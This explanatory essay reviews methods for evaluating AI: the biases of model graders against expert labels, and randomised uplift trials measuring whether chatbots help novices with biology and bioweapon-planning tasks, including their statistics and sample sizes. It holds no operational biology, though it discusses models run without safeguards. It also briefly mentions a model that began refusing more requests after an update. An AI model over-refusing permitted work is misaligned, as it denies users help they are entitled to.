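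Other problems can look like favouritism towards a related model. In Fiedler's biology test, the newer Gemma 4 was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers (0.18) than in Qwen's (0.53). Mistral Large, which is from another company, had the same difficulty, so Gemma 3's answers were probably harder to mark.

Grading with a different model from the one being tested is sensible but not always possible. In a comparison of all the leading developers' models, every strong grader is related to one of the models being compared. It helps to use graders from two or more companies and to have experts mark some answers from each model.

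### Judging research proposals

AI models grade worst when they have no checklist to score against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. No later result shows which proposal was better, so the test has to treat the researchers' preference as the correct answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They first scored alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

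Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter measure, limited to the 50 pairs in which the same second researcher scored both proposals, gives 83%. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 the highest, while guessing gives 50%. Baig and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability did not obviously help. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, which is too wide to rank most of these models but narrow enough to separate the best one from the researchers.

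Baig and colleagues found two causes of the models' errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on that. When the team removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. Evaluators can fix both problems fairly easily by averaging over the two orders and leaving out the prompt. Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts.

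A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The criticism is fair, because the result is about quick judgements and more time might raise the scores of both groups.

### When experts disagree

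All of these methods treat the expert's score as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that experts either agree or have settled their differences by a fixed procedure. But before the *TASTE* researchers talked to each other, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If two experts can't agree, it is unclear what counts as an error by the grader.

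Some disagreement comes from carelessness or missing information, which a conversation can fix. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know the relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Overall agreement was 49% after discussion, no higher than before. It rose only where researchers were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%.

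Keeping only the confident judgements makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the borderline cases, where a grader is most likely to go wrong. A dataset without these cases will make graders look better than they are. In its guidance, Anthropic asks for experts to be involved, particularly at the border between pass and fail.

The best reply to the objection is to report how well the experts agree with each other and judge the model graders by that standard. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several models marked the same responses to 101 tasks. The best graders had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, close to the experts' kappa of 0.589 with each other. Similarly, the pharmacologist's 0.48 would be poor if she and a colleague reached 0.8, but ordinary if they reached 0.5.

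A grader can match the experts' kappa and still be biased. If two experts differ at random, their disagreements largely cancel out over 1,000 replies, and both give a model nearly the same average. A grader with the same kappa that always errs on the lenient side gives a higher average. Evaluators therefore also need the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and each expert's separate marks. In its 2024 call, Anthropic asked for one ground-truth score per answer, which would hide how much the experts had disagreed.

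## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Even if reliable graders show that a chatbot gives safe advice on 90% of the pharmacologist's questions, she won't know whether patients who use it take safer combinations of drugs. They may forget to mention the antibiotic, misread the answer or ignore it. To find out, she would have to give the chatbot to some patients, leave others with their usual sources, and compare what the two groups do.

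Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in people's performance caused by access to a model, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign who gets the model, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. People working with a model may do better or worse than the model's own test score, which is measured without users.

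Researchers can express uplift as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. If 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise from 0.25 to 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.7. It isn't always clear which measure a report uses.

Anthropic's 2024 call sought motivated participants and better software so that such trials could run regularly with thousands of people.

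### Three studies in biology

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024 in which eight people tried basic procedures with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well. The company also ran several small written trials. In one, described in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4. All the participants still ran into critical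 failures.

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times and significantly higher from 5 times. Opus 4 came in under the lower limit, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. That was sensible, because each of the two averages has a range of plus or minus 13 points, which Anthropic doesn't explain. Even if this is only the spread of nine people's scores, a rough calculation puts the true ratio anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.6. No model could have reached the upper limit in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and a perfect score with Claude would have been an uplift of 4.

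The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

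Models alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The study also has a design weakness. Ten of the 57 people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between having AI and not having it in a fixed order, not a random one.

The third study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 novices through 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, provided the laboratory, safe substitute materials and five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, but no instructions. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters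 off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The secondary results looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

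### How all three results can be true

The tasks in these trials were very different. A model can write much of a plan or answer a biology question by itself, so a novice with AI can score well by passing on its output, but someone still has to do laboratory work by hand. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

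A trial's result also depends on how it is scored. Anthropic's rubric gave partial credit for a plan, while Active Site's main measure counted only people who had finished all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people start and make more progress, but rarely to finish in eight weeks.

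Uplift also depends on what the control group has. Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from AI on every problem set except one, a long virology task on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Both groups had the key scientific paper, so the models probably had less to add, although some models also refused to help and part of the participants' instructions was missing.

Anthropic's 2.53 lies inside Active Site's interval, which ends at 2.62, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Small trials leave so much uncertainty that an impressive result and a disappointing one can both be consistent with the same modest effect.

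### Why a trial might need thousands of people

Active Site had expected far more people to succeed. It assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. It calculated that 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting such a difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, but these figures were still much too high.

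The chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* is the success rate without AI and *q* the rate with it. This gives:

| Effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
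| The effect Active Site planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% | about 65 |
| Three times the odds, at the observed baseline | 6.6% | 17.5% | about 140 |
| Twice the odds, at the observed baseline | 6.6% | 12.4% | about 400 |
| 1.42 times the success rate, at the observed baseline | 6.6% | 9.4% | about 1,500 |

Active Site's trial had about 76 people per group. Active Site calculated, using a slightly different test, that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. The last row best supports Anthropic's figure of "thousands". If the true effect on finishing the core tasks is as modest as the pooled estimate, a trial needs 3,000 people to detect it reliably.

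A trial needs fewer participants if it measures something that more people achieve. At the 55% baseline for growing cells, detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 140 people per group instead of 400. But growing cells is further from the danger the trial is meant to measure.

Few trials are close to the size Anthropic wanted. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers for the research institute RAND about 16 studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

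A trial is probably easier to scale when its task is short and online. Active Site had to supply benches, equipment, safety training and 156 hours of supervised laboratory time for each person, and an online trial needs none of these.

### Participants and software

Active Site's trial suggests that paying participants can solve much of the motivation problem. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus at the end, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. But it recruited them around Boston, and 81% were undergraduates. Students may be a fair stand-in for novices, but their persistence and aims may differ from those of terrorists, whom nobody can recruit for a trial.

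Paying participants for success makes them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to secretly use AI. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the people answering their written questions had little reason to cheat because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. Without a bonus, they also may not have tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

Research teams still put together their own software. Active Site combined a medical research database, two programs that tracked computer use, network filters and a custom homepage. Scale AI used its own platform alongside shared documents, a spreadsheet and timers. Paskov and colleagues found that teams keep having to reinvent methods, and their interviewees wanted shared libraries of tasks. Common software for assigning people to groups, recording their use of AI and analysing the results would save each new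 team some work. It would help online trials most, since they have no laboratory to pay for.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Control groups are harder to keep away from AI than from a trial drug, because anyone can open a chatbot. If people in the control group use AI, the groups become more alike and the trial underestimates uplift. Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, and kept the groups in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people in its control group later admitted to some use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested letting participants admit to AI use at the end of a trial without losing pay.

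As AI becomes part of ordinary search, a control group without it becomes less realistic. Anthropic's baseline was what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. That is a reasonable way to measure the total effect of AI, but it doesn't show how much a new model adds to the models people already have. A trial could measure both by including a third group that uses an older model.

**Models that change during the trial.** Active Site's participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but it measured the effect of a changing set of models. One interviewee had seen a supposedly unchanged model begin refusing more requests after an unannounced update. Developers can solve this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version.

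**Differences in skill with AI.** Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning groups, so the training could not favour one group. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Trials can also measure people's prior experience with AI and balance the groups on it. How much training to give depends on the question. A trial with untrained people shows what a model does for users today. Training people well gives a better idea of what the model may do for users who have had years of practice.

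**Participants know which group they are in.** There is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People who have one may work harder because they expect to succeed, and people without one may lose heart. Active Site hid the groups from the statisticians and the staff who assessed the samples, which prevents biased assessment but not changes in participants' effort. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, which is mildly reassuring. If the aim is to predict what happens when people get AI, their expectations are arguably part of the effect.

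Active Site finished collecting data for its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which are now far behind the best, so the results are weak evidence of how much today's models would help. Repeating the trial for every release would be too slow and expensive, which is a serious obstacle to Anthropic's hope for regular trials.

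In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) propose running one or more large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps. Researchers would then turn those moments into tests that any new model can take without human participants. This is a good way to get more out of an expensive trial, but researchers would still have to check periodically that the tests predict what people can do with AI.

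### Description or statistics

Romero-Severson and colleagues also question whether uplift trials should aim for statistical power. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, they gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day biology task. Three of the five with only the internet and four of the five with ChatGPT completed it within two attempts. A final chemical test confirmed success for two people in the internet-only group and three in the ChatGPT group.

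The groups' results differed by only one person, so these numbers are almost useless as a measure of uplift. The researchers learned more by watching the participants. In early sessions, ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Based on such observations, the researchers suggest that models might limit misuse by refusing to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. They also argue that people's abilities and motivation vary too much for formal hypothesis testing to make sense, and that trials should aim to describe in detail how AI changes what people do.

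The conclusion goes too far. Trials use large random groups because people vary, and observation alone can't show how often AI makes the difference between failure and success. Applying Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 times also requires a number. But the researchers are right that recording only pass or fail wastes information, and Active Site's 22 recorded steps show that a trial can collect detail and count it.

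*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, sets out 33 rules drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics. They include registering the plan in advance, tracking who actually uses AI, and calculating the necessary sample size. For new claims about AI's effects, the paper recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI had no effect. In the example above, detecting a doubling of the odds would require about 680 people per group under the stricter standard, up from about 400.

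A strict threshold protects well against false claims that AI helps. In a safety decision, though, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that mistake more likely unless the trial is also larger. Effect sizes with confidence intervals, which the guidelines also call for, are more useful here. A developer deciding on safeguards should consider whether it could accept an effect as large as 2.62, the top of Active Site's interval.

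Outsiders can check such reasoning only if developers publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its formal requirements cover benchmarks but not uplift trials. For trials, it offers only preliminary advice to report how participants were recruited, what AI training they had, which safeguards were active and what the sample was too small to show. A full standard for trials should require developers to explain figures like the "± 13%" that Anthropic reported without explanation.

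### Novices or experts

All three biology studies tested novices, but help for experts may matter more. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 0.01% to 0.04%, and a skilled team's chance from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance is multiplied by 4 and the team's by only 1.5, but the team's chance rises by 10 percentage points and the novice's by 0.03. It would take more than 300 such novices to add as much risk as one such team. Experts are also better at noticing when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this as a reason AI has helped trained scientists more than it helped the novices in their study.

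The case for studying novices is that there are far more of them, and a lack of skill may be the main thing stopping the ones who want to do harm. The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Both groups need testing. A report should give both the difference in success rates and their ratio.

Anthropic has also tested experts, in a trial described in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. Participants using that model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than with earlier models, but the remaining errors meant that their protocols would not have worked. Trials like this are hard to make larger. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and there are far fewer virologists than lawyers.
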